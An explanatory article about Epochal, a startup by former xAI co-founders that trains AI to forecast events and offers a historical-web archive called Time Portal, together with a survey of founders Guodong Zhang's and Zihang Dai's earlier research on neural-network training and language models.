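# Epochal's founders, its early hires and Guodong Zhang's $100 million investment

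## What Epochal is and who is behind it

Epochal is a company that wants to train AI to forecast events. Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss announced it on 24 November 2026 and the same day released its first product, Time Portal, which lets AI systems search the web as it was at a chosen moment in the past. All three founders were on the founding team of xAI, which Elon Musk launched in 2023. xAI makes the Grok models and merged with SpaceX in February 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* that all of Musk's xAI co-founders have left the company.

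Zhang, Epochal's chief executive, is investing $100 million of his own money in the company, Bloomberg reported on the day of the launch. Bloomberg's sources were people familiar with the matter, and Epochal declined to comment on its funding, according to InternetUA's *ШІ зазирне у минуле інтернету, щоб передбачати майбутнє* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the story. The company has named no other investor.

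Epochal offers Time Portal to developers as a place to train and test forecasting systems. Time Portal makes no forecasts itself. Epochal also plans to build its own frontier model, one that competes with the most capable in existence, to help people make decisions, according to 东方财富网's *xAI三名元老创办Epochal押注AI预测 称“超人类水平的预测将重塑几乎所有行业* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. In the same report, the company claims that the ability to predict the future is the best measure of intelligence, because it takes a deep understanding of the real world. It also claims that superhuman forecasting will reshape almost every industry, because every decision is a prediction.

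The first claim is closer to a definition than a finding. The second goes a bit far, because a decision depends on what the person deciding wants as well as on what is likely to happen. Someone who knows that the chance of rain is 40% still has to weigh a wet coat against carrying an umbrella all day. But for a retailer ordering stock or a bank setting the terms of a loan, the forecast may be most of the problem.

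### The three founders

Guodong Zhang is a machine learning researcher who, before joining xAI, studied how neural networks learn and how to make their training faster and more stable. According to 东方财富网, he reported directly to Musk at xAI and ran projects including the coding tool Grok Code. Cedar News' *Epochal launches with $100M to help developers train predictive AI models* (2026) names Zhang as the company's chief executive and the source of its capital.

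Zihang Dai's background is in research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Grok. Dai worked at Carnegie Mellon University and Google and is best known for Transformer-XL and XLNet, two language model designs from 2019.

Manuel Kroiss was an engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He worked there on software for reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by trial and error.

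These are different specialties, and a company that means to train its own forecasting model needs all of them.

### How such models learn

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A modern language model has billions of them. Training means finding weights that give a low loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. In gradient descent, a computer works out how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η × (slope of the loss at *w*), where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

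An example with one weight shows how the learning rate affects training. Suppose the loss is (*w* − 3)², which is lowest at *w* = 3, and training starts at *w* = 5. The loss is then 4 and the slope is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 4.6 and the loss falls to 2.56. With a learning rate of 1.1, the weight moves past the target to 0.6 and the loss rises to 5.76. Choosing steps large enough to train quickly but small enough not to raise the loss is easy here. It is hard with billions of weights that affect one another, and much of the research on training is about this problem.

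Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of a language model's training, uses a very large collection of text. The model reads a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next fragment of a word). The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so the loss is 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.11 if it was 90%. To get better at predicting the next word, the model has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how the world works.

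Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier designs read a text in order and compressed everything so far into a running summary. In a transformer, each position in the text can draw directly on other positions, with weightings that the network computes separately for each passage. For example, in "the committee kept the rate unchanged because it feared inflation", the position of "it" can draw heavily on "committee" and hardly at all on "rate". Modern chips can also process many positions at the same time, which makes pretraining on huge collections of text practical.

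Pretraining needs text that already contains the right answer. For many tasks no such text exists, so developers use reinforcement learning. The system acts, something scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more probable. The score provides little information, since it is often one number after hundreds of steps and doesn't show which steps helped. The system therefore has to make many attempts, and running them at scale is itself an engineering problem.

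Reinforcement learning matters especially for AI agents. *前xAI創始成員成立新創 推「時光入口」助AI模擬歷史預測未來* (林, 2026) defines an agent as an assistant that plans its own steps and uses tools to reach a goal. An agent asked whether a central bank will cut its interest rate next month might search for the bank's latest statement, read two or three analyses, and look up how often the bank has changed rates in similar conditions before giving a probability of 35%. Good training would improve the searching and reading as well as the final estimate.

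### Prediction markets and AI forecasters

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts about events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If it trades at 62 cents, traders as a group consider the event roughly 62% likely, and anyone who believes the real chance is 70% can buy it and expect to make 8 cents before fees. Kalshi and Polymarket are two of the best-known exchanges. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that in 2026 such markets "went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion dollar industry".

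Prediction markets give anyone building a forecasting system questions with written rules for deciding the answer, and prices that serve as a strong benchmark. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Across 12 domains, and over periods from hours to years, the crowd's forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

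AI systems were already competing in these markets before Epochal appeared. Alexander, writing in July 2026, describes the usual "AI superforecaster" as an existing frontier model inside a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice. One startup founder told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said that their system was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims but grants that the stock market result could be luck. These results may not be typical, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at a conference. Instead of building a scaffold around an existing model, Epochal wants to train forecasting into the model itself.

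### Why a forecast can train a model

Unlike most other difficult judgments, a forecast can eventually be checked against what happened. The model gives a probability, and once the outcome is known, a simple formula scores the probability against it, so nobody has to judge how well the answer was argued.

*Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026), in Le Monde Informatique, includes a screenshot of Time Portal with a question about whether a computer could beat a chess champion, as seen from 31 December 1995. A more precise question is whether a computer will beat the reigning world champion in a match before the end of 1997. An agent limited to what people knew in 1995 might answer 70%. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, so the outcome counts as 1 and the squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If Kasparov had not lost, the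 outcome would count as 0 and the squared error would be (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always answered 50% would score 0.25 whatever happened.

The wording of the question matters as much as the formula, because a model trained on badly worded questions learns from wrong marks. For example, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match, so "beat the champion by the end of 1996" would resolve yes if it meant a game and no if it meant a match.

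Squared error also has a mathematical virtue: it rewards honesty. Let *q* be the real chance of an event and *p* the probability that the forecaster states. The average squared error is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't reduce. The first term disappears only when *p* equals *q*. If the real chance is 70%, a forecaster who says so has an average error of 0.21. Saying 50% raises the error to 0.25, and saying 99% raises it to about 0.29. Training a model to reduce this error therefore rewards it for reporting what the evidence supports, and overconfidence doesn't improve its score in the long run.

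That guarantee holds on average and can fail badly on any one question. Suppose an agent attempts the chess question three times and answers 40%, 70% and 90%. Because Deep Blue won, the 90% attempt scores best, and reinforcement learning will make whatever led to it more likely, even if that attempt was merely reckless. Only other questions, on which the confident answer turned out wrong, can correct this. So the method needs a very large number of fairly independent questions, because even a thousand questions about one election night share much of the same luck.

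Getting that many questions is hard. Nobody can know the answers to questions about the real future in advance, but their scores arrive weeks or years later, which is very slow for a process that depends on repetition. Questions about the past can be scored at once, and there are decades of them, but they are prone to leakage, meaning that information from after the chosen date reaches the model. This can happen through search, if the agent looks up "computer chess" on today's web and finds an article about Deep Blue. The information can also be in the model already, because pretraining text from later years mentions the result repeatedly. A model with leaked information can score almost perfectly without having learned anything about forecasting.

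Epochal makes the case for its product by arguing that today's models learn from an internet that already shows how things turned out, while people have to choose before they know, according to Constantin. Faisal (2026), in *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million*, compares the approach to backtesting in finance, where traders run a strategy on old market data to see how it would have done. The comparison is useful, but it also points to a risk. Backtests are notorious for looking better than real trading, often because they included some information from the future or because someone tried many strategies and kept the one that happened to fit. An archive that cuts off search results at a given minute addresses one source of leakage, but it doesn't remove what a model remembers from pretraining. The developer must therefore also pick events later than the model's training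 text, or use a model trained only on old text.

Epochal ultimately wants to help with decisions, which also requires some forecasts that can't be scored. A manager considering a price rise needs to know what sales would be with and without it. Only one of those futures will occur, so only one of the two forecasts can be scored. Training on events that did happen may well improve both forecasts, since they draw on much of the same knowledge, but squared error alone cannot show that both have improved.

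### Where the information comes from

Nearly everything publicly known about Epochal's aims and product, including the size of the archive and the results of the company's own test, comes from its blog posts and developer documentation. The $100 million figure comes from Bloomberg's report of 24 November. Most other coverage repeats the company's material, Bloomberg's report or both.

Half a dozen articles in three or four languages give the $100 million figure, but they probably all rely on one Bloomberg report. InternetUA took its article from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which took it from Bloomberg. 林, who compiled foreign reports for a Taiwanese outlet, also cites Bloomberg, and Constantin and Le Monde Informatique credit it with the figure. The article on 东方财富网 is a reprint from the Chinese agency Cailian Press, whose reporter had also looked at Epochal's website and documentation.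 Faisal states Zhang's investment as fact.

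## Guodong Zhang's research on how neural networks train, before 2023

Zhang did most of his research on training at the University of Toronto, where he spent about six years before joining xAI. He had studied information engineering at Zhejiang University, where he came first in his major three years running and won the university's highest scholarship, according to *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026), an article on Epochal by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. He moved to Toronto in 2017 for a master's degree and then a doctorate. The article also lists internships at Microsoft Research Asia, Google Brain and DeepMind.

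His papers fit that account. He and six others wrote *Deformable Convolutional Networks*, a 2017 computer vision paper from Microsoft Research Asia. A 2019 paper lists Google Brain as one of his affiliations, with a footnote about Google's student researcher program, and he wrote a 2022 paper with two DeepMind researchers. The bibliography page *Guodong Zhang* lists his 2023 doctoral thesis as *Deep Learning Dynamics: From Minimization to Games*. Minimization means lowering a single loss, and the games are problems in which two or more learners have competing objectives.

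Goldberg (2023) interviewed Zhang for the university just before he graduated, in *The future of AI is in good hands*. Zhang said his research aimed for fast training, good performance on new data and accurate estimates of uncertainty. He planned to work on large language models in industry, and soon worked on pretraining Grok.

### The noisy quadratic model

The earlier one-weight example of gradient descent used the exact slope of the loss. In real training, computing the exact slope would mean going through the whole data set before every step, so the computer estimates it from a batch, a small random sample of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

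A larger batch gives a better estimate, and many chips can share the work of processing it. Experiments at Google in 2018 had shown that doubling the batch size at first halves the number of training steps needed. Beyond a critical batch size, the gains shrink and eventually vanish, so adding chips raises the cost but hardly speeds up training.

In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) studied how the critical batch size depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns slope estimates into changes to the weights. They used the noisy quadratic model, which other researchers had introduced years before. It is a simplified training problem in which a formula gives the average loss after any number of steps. They set it up to resemble real networks, then tested its predictions on them.

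Take one direction in which the weights can move, and let *x* be the distance from the best point. The loss is ½*hx*², where *h*, the curvature, sets how steeply it rises. The true slope is *hx*, but the estimate also contains random noise with an average of zero and a variance of *c*/*B*. Here *c* is the variance for a single example and *B* is the batch size. With a step size (learning rate) of α, one step gives

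new *x* = (1 − α*h*)*x* − α × noise.

Squaring both sides produces a cross term, *x* times the noise. It averages out to zero, because the noise has no tendency to point either way whatever *x* is. What remains is

average new *x*² = (1 − α*h*)² × average old *x*² + α²*c*/*B*.

So each step shrinks the old distance and adds some new noise. As long as α*h* is below 2, these effects eventually balance, and the average of *x*² settles at a value *v* that further steps don't change:

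*v* = (1 − α*h*)²*v* + α²*c*/*B*.

Since 1 − (1 − α*h*)² equals α*h*(2 − α*h*), this gives *v* = α*c*/(*Bh*(2 − α*h*)). Multiplying by ½*h* converts the squared distance into a loss:

long-run excess loss = α*c*/(2*B*(2 − α*h*)).

Training at a fixed step size can't bring the average loss below this, however long it lasts. For *h* = *c* = 1 and α = 0.1, the excess loss is 0.1/(2 × 1.9), or about 0.026, with one example per batch, and about 0.0026 with ten. If training starts at *x* = 1, where the loss is 0.5, the average loss falls below 0.01 in 20 steps with ten examples per batch, but never does with one example at this step size.

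A smaller step size would lower the floor but slow the approach to it. With the best fixed step size for each batch, reaching 0.01 takes 86 steps at *B* = 1 (α of about 0.034) and 9 steps at *B* = 10 (α of about 0.29). This is close to perfect scaling, since ten times the batch needs roughly a tenth of the steps. At *B* = 50, a single step with α = 1 is enough. A batch of 500 also needs one step, so even this toy problem has a critical batch size, and the extra 450 examples save no time.

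Real networks have many directions with very different curvatures. Zhang and colleagues set the curvatures in the model to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000, which closely matched estimates from a small image network. They also assumed that the noise in each direction was proportional to its curvature. They found that this held closely for an image network and moderately well for a transformer.

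Such a wide range of curvatures is a problem for plain SGD. The step size must be small enough not to overshoot in the steepest direction, but at α = 1, a step in the flattest direction covers only 0.01% of the remaining distance, so halving that distance takes about 6,900 steps. These flat directions are the main reason training is slow with large batches, while noise is the main obstacle with small ones.

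This explains why the model predicted that momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous movement to each new step, would help with large batches. If the fraction is 0.9, steps in flat directions add up to about ten times their normal length. With a small batch, noise keeps the step size small enough that plain SGD could get the same effect by raising it tenfold. With a large batch, plain SGD can't do this because it would overshoot in the steep directions.

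Second-order methods use estimates of the curvature to take longer steps in flat directions and shorter ones in steep directions. K-FAC, for example, approximates the curvature one layer at a time. Adam, the usual choice for language models, is cruder and adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's slopes. According to the model, methods like these would raise the critical batch size more than momentum does, and would also help a little with small batches. Most of the gain comes with large batches because these methods also amplify noise.

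Zhang and colleagues then trained five kinds of network on three image recognition tasks and one language task. They tuned the settings separately for every combination of network, optimizer and batch size, with at least 100 trials each, and counted the steps needed to reach a target. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case. Adding momentum to plain SGD made no difference at small batch sizes but let it use larger batches efficiently, as predicted. Adam and K-FAC sometimes needed fewer steps than SGD even with the smallest batches.

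Two of the model's other predictions also held in tests on small image networks. The best step size grew in proportion to the batch size at first and then, for plain SGD, levelled off. Keeping a running average of the weights cancelled some of the noise, which reduced the number of steps needed with small batches but made little difference with large ones.

The agreement is impressive for a model that runs in seconds, when careful experiments on real networks can take weeks or months. But the model matches only the shape of the curves, and doesn't give the right batch size for a particular network. The largest language model in the experiments was a two-layer transformer. Counting steps also makes K-FAC look more efficient, because it does more work per step. For one of the image networks, the differences between optimizers became much smaller when the target was accuracy on the training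 data instead of on new data.

### Natural gradient descent

Zhang also studied natural gradient descent, which K-FAC approximates. Natural gradient descent measures the length of a step by how much the network's predictions change, whereas ordinary gradient descent measures it by how far the weights move. With natural gradient descent, a weight that hardly affects the predictions can move a long way in one step, while a weight that strongly affects them moves only a little.

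Researchers expected natural gradient descent to be faster, but nobody had proved it for nonlinear networks. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved it under two conditions. At the start of training, the network must be flexible enough to adjust its output on each training example separately, and the way its outputs respond to changes in the weights must stay nearly constant during training. Under these conditions, the squared error after *k* steps is at most (1 − η)^*k* times the initial error, where η is the step size. With η = 0.5, ten steps cut the error by a factor of more than 1,000.

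They showed that very wide two-layer networks meet both conditions with high probability. For these networks the step size η can be close to 1, and in the limit of infinite width training converges in one step. Earlier proofs for ordinary gradient descent needed a step size that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Zhang and colleagues also proved that K-FAC finds a solution with zero training error, and that natural gradient descent has the same guarantee on new data as gradient descent. The second result mattered because many researchers suspected that faster optimizers found solutions that worked less well on new data.

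The proof's weakness is that it needs a very wide network. The number of units must grow with the fourth power of the number of examples, so twice the data needs 16 times the width. For 1,000 examples, the fourth power is a trillion. The theorem supports the intuition behind K-FAC but doesn't show how fast a network of practical size will train.

An earlier paper, *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2017), used natural gradients to estimate a network's uncertainty. A network normally learns a single value for each weight, but a Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values, and the spread of its predictions across that range indicates how uncertain they are. The paper showed that adding suitable random noise to the weights during natural gradient training fits this range automatically. On standard tests of numerical prediction, the noisy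 version of K-FAC predicted better than existing methods, and its uncertainty estimates were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much slower reference method. Zhang and Shengyang Sun contributed equally to the paper. Of these works, it is the closest to forecasting, where a system also needs to estimate its uncertainty.

### Why weight decay works

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each training step. Developers had used it for decades because it tends to make networks more accurate on new data. The usual explanation was that small weights keep a network simple, so it can't fit every random quirk in its training examples.

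That explanation fails for networks with batch normalization, a standard component that rescales a layer's signals using their average and spread across the batch. If all the weights feeding into such a layer double, normalization keeps the output the same. Shrinking the weights therefore can't make the network simpler, yet weight decay still improved its accuracy.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, found that how weight decay helps depends on the optimizer and the network. With SGD or Adam and batch normalization, it works mainly by raising the effective learning rate. Only the direction of a layer's weights matters in this setting, and a step of a given length changes that direction less when the weights are larger. For a given learning rate, the effective rate falls roughly with the square of the weights' size, so doubling every weight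 cuts it to about a quarter. Without weight decay, the weights grew and the effective rate fell tenfold in the first 50 passes through the data. Higher learning rates make training noisier, and earlier research had found that this noise helps a network do well on new examples.

An experiment supports this. Zhang and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, but after every pass rescaled its weights to the length they had in a network with weight decay. It left the predictions unchanged and altered only the effective learning rate. The rescaling eliminated almost all of the accuracy gap between the networks. That gap was about four percentage points on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, where SGD reached 77.7% with weight decay and 73.6% without.

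With K-FAC and no batch normalization, weight decay seems to work in a way closer to the traditional explanation, making the network's output less sensitive to small changes in the input. In one network, weight decay reduced a measure of that sensitivity from 2,115 to 64 with K-FAC, but only from 2,765 to 1,074 with SGD. The mathematical argument for this effect is exact only for linear networks, so the evidence for other networks comes from the measurements.

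Weight decay has another effect when K-FAC is used with batch normalization. For stability, K-FAC adds a constant to its curvature estimates before dividing by them. As the weights grow, the estimated curvature shrinks and the constant starts to dominate, so K-FAC comes to behave like an ordinary optimizer. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small.

The rescaling experiment is the most convincing part of the paper because it changed only the suspected cause. But the tests used small images, and Zhang and colleagues expected there were other mechanisms to be found.

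### Deep networks without skip connections

A skip connection, or shortcut, copies a signal past several layers and adds it back to their output. Most very deep networks, including ResNets, the standard image networks of the late 2010s, depend on shortcuts. One drawback of shortcuts is that they take up memory, about 40% of what a 50-layer ResNet uses for its internal signals. There is also evidence that ResNets behave like a collection of shallower networks, which leaves open whether truly deep networks can learn well.

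In a deep network without shortcuts, different inputs tend to become more alike as they pass through the layers. Each layer applies an activation function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Two unrelated inputs start with a similarity of 0, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. In a wide network with random starting weights, their similarity is about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. After 50 layers it is about 0.99, and the output contains almost no information about which input it came from.

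Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, fixed this by adjusting the activation function. They used the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a slope instead of setting them to zero. At a slope of 1 it changes nothing, so the similarity between two unrelated inputs stays at 0, but the network is linear and can't learn anything complicated. At a slope of 0 it is the ordinary ReLU. Before training, Zhang and colleagues computed the slope that gives two unrelated inputs a chosen similarity at the end of the network, usually 0.9 or 0.95. They did this by applying a formula for one layer as many times as there are layers and running a quick numerical search, which adds almost no computation to training.

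They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using networks with neither shortcuts nor normalization layers. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of these networks and of standard ResNets after 90 and 180 passes through the data.

| Layers | Optimizer | ResNet, 90 passes | No shortcuts, 90 passes | ResNet, 180 passes | No shortcuts, 180 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
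| 50 | K-FAC | 76.4 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| 50 | SGD | 76.3 | 71.0 | 76.6 | 72.3 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 77.8 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 75.9 |
| 101 | SGD | 77.9 | 70.0 | 77.6 | 73.8 |

With K-FAC and longer training, the 50-layer network came within 0.6 points of the ResNet. A 101-layer network trained with SGD reached 70.0% accuracy with the new initialization method, but only 41.6% with an older one. But extra depth improved the networks without shortcuts only when they were trained longer with SGD. In the other settings it slightly lowered their accuracy, while the ResNets improved in every setting.

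The large gap between K-FAC and SGD resembles results from the noisy quadratic model. The main experiments used batches of 1,024 images, above SGD's critical batch size. Smaller batches helped SGD, but K-FAC was still 1.8 points ahead at 128 images. Zhang and colleagues suspected that removing shortcuts makes the curvature more uneven, which slows simple optimizers. SGD caught up after slightly more than twice as many passes through the data.

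This was an advance on a hard problem, but it did not make shortcuts unnecessary. A developer who wants the most accurate image classifier would still choose the ResNet from that table. Transformers also use shortcuts, and the paper's experiments were all on image networks.

### Whether AI companies used the research

In the 2023 interview, Zhang told Goldberg that his work on the noisy quadratic model "has already been used by many big industrial labs", including Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, in training their latest models. The interview includes no model names and no comment from the companies. 量子位 also reports the claim, citing the same interview.

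*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) offers some independent support for the research's influence, crediting the 2019 paper with useful qualitative insights into how optimizers affect the critical batch size. However, the tool it cites as used in training a large language model, GPT-3, is the gradient noise scale, which estimates the critical batch size from the noise in the gradients. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published that tool in 2018, several months before Zhang's paper.

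The claim is plausible, especially for Google, because Zhang wrote the 2019 paper with researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind. DeepMind also hosts public code for the method in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*. At OpenAI, McCandlish's work addressed many of the same questions, so it is hard to tell what Zhang's added. A lab could easily have used the ideas to choose its experiments without mentioning them in a publication, but neither the interview nor the 2026 paper gives an example.

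### What later research kept and changed

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found essentially that the best optimizer depends on batch size. Researchers were still studying this relationship when *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) appeared.

In the noisy quadratic model, the best learning rate for SGD grows in proportion to the batch size until the critical point. In its language-model experiments, *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) still uses this rule for SGD with momentum. For AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights, it increases the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Quadrupling the batch size therefore quadruples the learning rate for SGD with momentum but only doubles it for AdamW.

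*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) raises a related objection to the gradient noise scale. The theory behind the noise scale assumes plain SGD, but developers train language models with Adam, so it is unclear whether the measure gives the right critical batch size. This objection applies less to Zhang's model because it covers optimizers that correct for curvature. But the model represents both Adam and K-FAC by the same simple formula, with a correction that stays fixed throughout training, while real optimizers keep updating theirs.

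Developers can also find good settings by trial. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an openly released language model for writing code, describes testing many combinations of batch size and learning rate at several scales. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the best batch size grew by roughly 70% and the best learning rate fell by about a third. A fairly wide range of settings came within 1% of the best loss, but results worsened quickly outside that range.

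## Zihang Dai's research on language models, before 2023

Dai mostly worked on how to design a language model and what it should learn to predict, while Zhang studied how to train a given network. Dai studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a master's and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and joined Google Brain after finishing in 2020, according to 量子位. He had probably been working with Google before then, since his main papers from 2019 list both Carnegie Mellon and Google as his affiliations.

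Dai's closest collaborator in those years was Zhilin Yang, who later founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI. The two contributed equally to three papers on language models between 2017 and 2019. They rolled dice to decide whose name came first on the first paper, and swapped the order for each of the next two.

### The softmax bottleneck

The first of these papers is about the last step of a language model. By that point the network has turned the preceding text into a list of numbers, *h*, and it has another list of the same length, *w*, for each word in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the word a score, *h*·*w*. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all words.

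Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, showed that this step limits what a model can express. The logarithms of the true probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every word. If the lists have 400 entries, the model can only produce tables in which every row is a weighted sum of about 400 basic rows, however good the rest of the network is. Real language may need far more. For example, "north" often comes before "Korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has many such dependencies. Yang and colleagues could not prove that language needs more, because nobody has the true probabilities.

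To remove this limit, they computed several softmaxes, up to 15 in most of their tests, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This works because the logarithm of an average is not a weighted sum of the separate scores. On a benchmark of about a billion words, the method reduced perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10 with slightly fewer weights. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per word, so a perplexity of 40 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 40 words. But training usually took two to three times as long.

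### Why a fixed window cuts text apart

A forecasting agent that reads several long articles has to connect a detail in the first with a claim in the last. The transformer language models of 2018 could not do this. Their developers cut the training text into segments, often a few hundred characters long, and trained the model on each segment separately, so text before a segment could not affect predictions inside it.

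The cuts also came at a fixed count, often in the middle of a sentence. Suppose an article says "The committee met on Tuesday. It left the interest rate unchanged", and a segment ends after "left the". The next segment starts with "interest", and the model has to predict "rate" from that word alone. In *Transformer-XL* (2019), Dai, Yang and colleagues called this problem context fragmentation. It makes training inefficient because the model repeatedly has to guess words that the preceding text would have made easy to predict.

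Testing such a model was slow because developers moved the window forward only one position at a time, to give each prediction as much context as possible, and recomputed everything inside it at every step.

### How Transformer-XL extends the window

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer gives every word a hidden state, a list of numbers that describes the word in its context, computed from the states in the layer below. Transformer-XL (XL stands for "extra long") keeps the states from the previous segment of text in memory, so each word in the next segment can draw on them as well as on earlier words in its own segment. Training treats the stored states as fixed and adjusts the weights only through the current segment, which limits the computation required.

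Each layer extends the model's reach by one segment, because the stored states already contain information from the segment before them. In a model with three layers and four-word segments, the third layer uses second-layer states stored from the previous segment. Those states were computed using first-layer states from the segment before that, which were computed using words from one segment earlier. Information can therefore come from up to 12 words before the current segment, and this maximum grows in proportion to the number of layers and the segment length.

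Stored states cause a problem with word order. Attention, the operation by which one position uses information from others, does not itself account for order, so the original transformer adds a code to each word for its position in the segment. With four-word segments, the second and sixth words of a text both get the code for position 2. When the model processes the seventh word, the codes don't show which of the two came just before it.

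Dai and Yang's solution was to use distances instead. Seen from the seventh word, the sixth is one step back and the second is five steps back, and this remains true wherever the segments begin. The score that determines how much one word draws on another is

score = *q*·*k* + *q*·*r* + *u*·*k* + *v*·*r*.

*q* comes from the word that draws on the other, *k* from the other word, and *r* from the distance between them. The model learns *u* and *v*, which are the same for every pair of words. The first term measures how well the two words match, and the second adjusts the score for a distance depending on the word that is drawing. The third raises the scores of some words whichever word draws on them, and the fourth raises the scores of some distances whatever the words are. A softmax turns the scores into weightings.

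Other researchers had already used relative positions for translation and music. The new formula kept the original transformer's wave-shaped position codes but applied them to the distances between words, which let a model use a longer memory in testing than in training. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the memory was 384 words in training and 1,600 in testing.

### What Transformer-XL gained

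Transformer-XL beat the best comparable results on five benchmarks. Lower numbers in the table are better. Bits per character is a measure similar to perplexity for models that predict one character at a time.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best other result | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 23.7 | 21.8 |
| Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 55.3 | 54.5 |
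| enwik8 | Bits per character | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| text8 | Bits per character | 1.13 | 1.08 |

On WikiText-103, Transformer-XL raised the typical probability of the correct word from about 4.9% to 5.5%, and it was nearly the same size as the model it outperformed. Its gain on Penn Treebank was small, and that comparison leaves out models that had an extra round of tuning. One of those, the 2017 model with several softmaxes, reached a perplexity of 54.44, slightly better than Transformer-XL. The most impressive result may be on enwik8, where a 12-layer Transformer-XL with 41 million weights matched a 64-layer transformer with 235 million.

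One experiment separated the two benefits of stored states. The sentences in One Billion Word are in random order, so a long memory doesn't help. Yet removing the stored states from a mid-sized model raised its perplexity from 25.2 to 27.1. The difference must come mostly from context fragmentation, because segment boundaries can still cut sentences in half when the text is shuffled.

Dai and colleagues measured how much context a model uses by finding the length beyond which more text no longer noticeably improved its predictions. On the hardest tenth of predictions, Transformer-XL used about 900 words. The best recurrent network, a type of model that came before transformers and keeps a running summary of the text, used 500, so the paper claimed an 80% longer context for Transformer-XL. In a comparison of smaller models, Transformer-XL used 700 words and an ordinary transformer used 128,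 a gain of about 450%.

The second figure somewhat overstates Transformer-XL's advantage. The ordinary transformer had trained on segments of about 128 words, so it could not use many more. Over all predictions, not only the hardest, the smaller Transformer-XL used 500 words, which reduces the gain to about 290%. Longer segments would have helped the ordinary transformer but taken more memory, and Transformer-XL also did better when both had the same amount of memory.

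Transformer-XL made predictions 1,874 times faster than the ordinary transformer with a context of 3,800 characters, and 363 times faster with 800 characters. The ordinary transformer made predictions by moving its window one position at a time, so these speedups, which don't apply to training, mainly reflect how much work that method repeated.

### XLNet and random prediction orders

Left-to-right language models predict each word using only the words before it. For many tasks, such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, the words after it are just as useful. BERT, a 2018 model from Google, uses the words on both sides. During training, about 15% of the words are replaced with a mask symbol, and the model learns to predict the original words.

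This method has two weaknesses. The mask symbol never appears in the texts BERT handles after pretraining, and BERT predicts each hidden word separately. Suppose two hidden words are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". BERT can learn that the first word is "New" or "Los" and the second "York" or "Angeles", each with a probability of 50%. Multiplying these gives "Los York" a probability of 25%, the same as each real city.

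*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) avoided both by having the model predict words one at a time in a random order. Every word keeps its position in the text, and only the order of the predictions changes. Four words have 24 possible orders, and for each order, multiplying the probabilities of the successive predictions gives the probability of the whole text. Since training uses many orders, the model predicts each word sometimes from words on its left, sometimes from words on its right and often from both.

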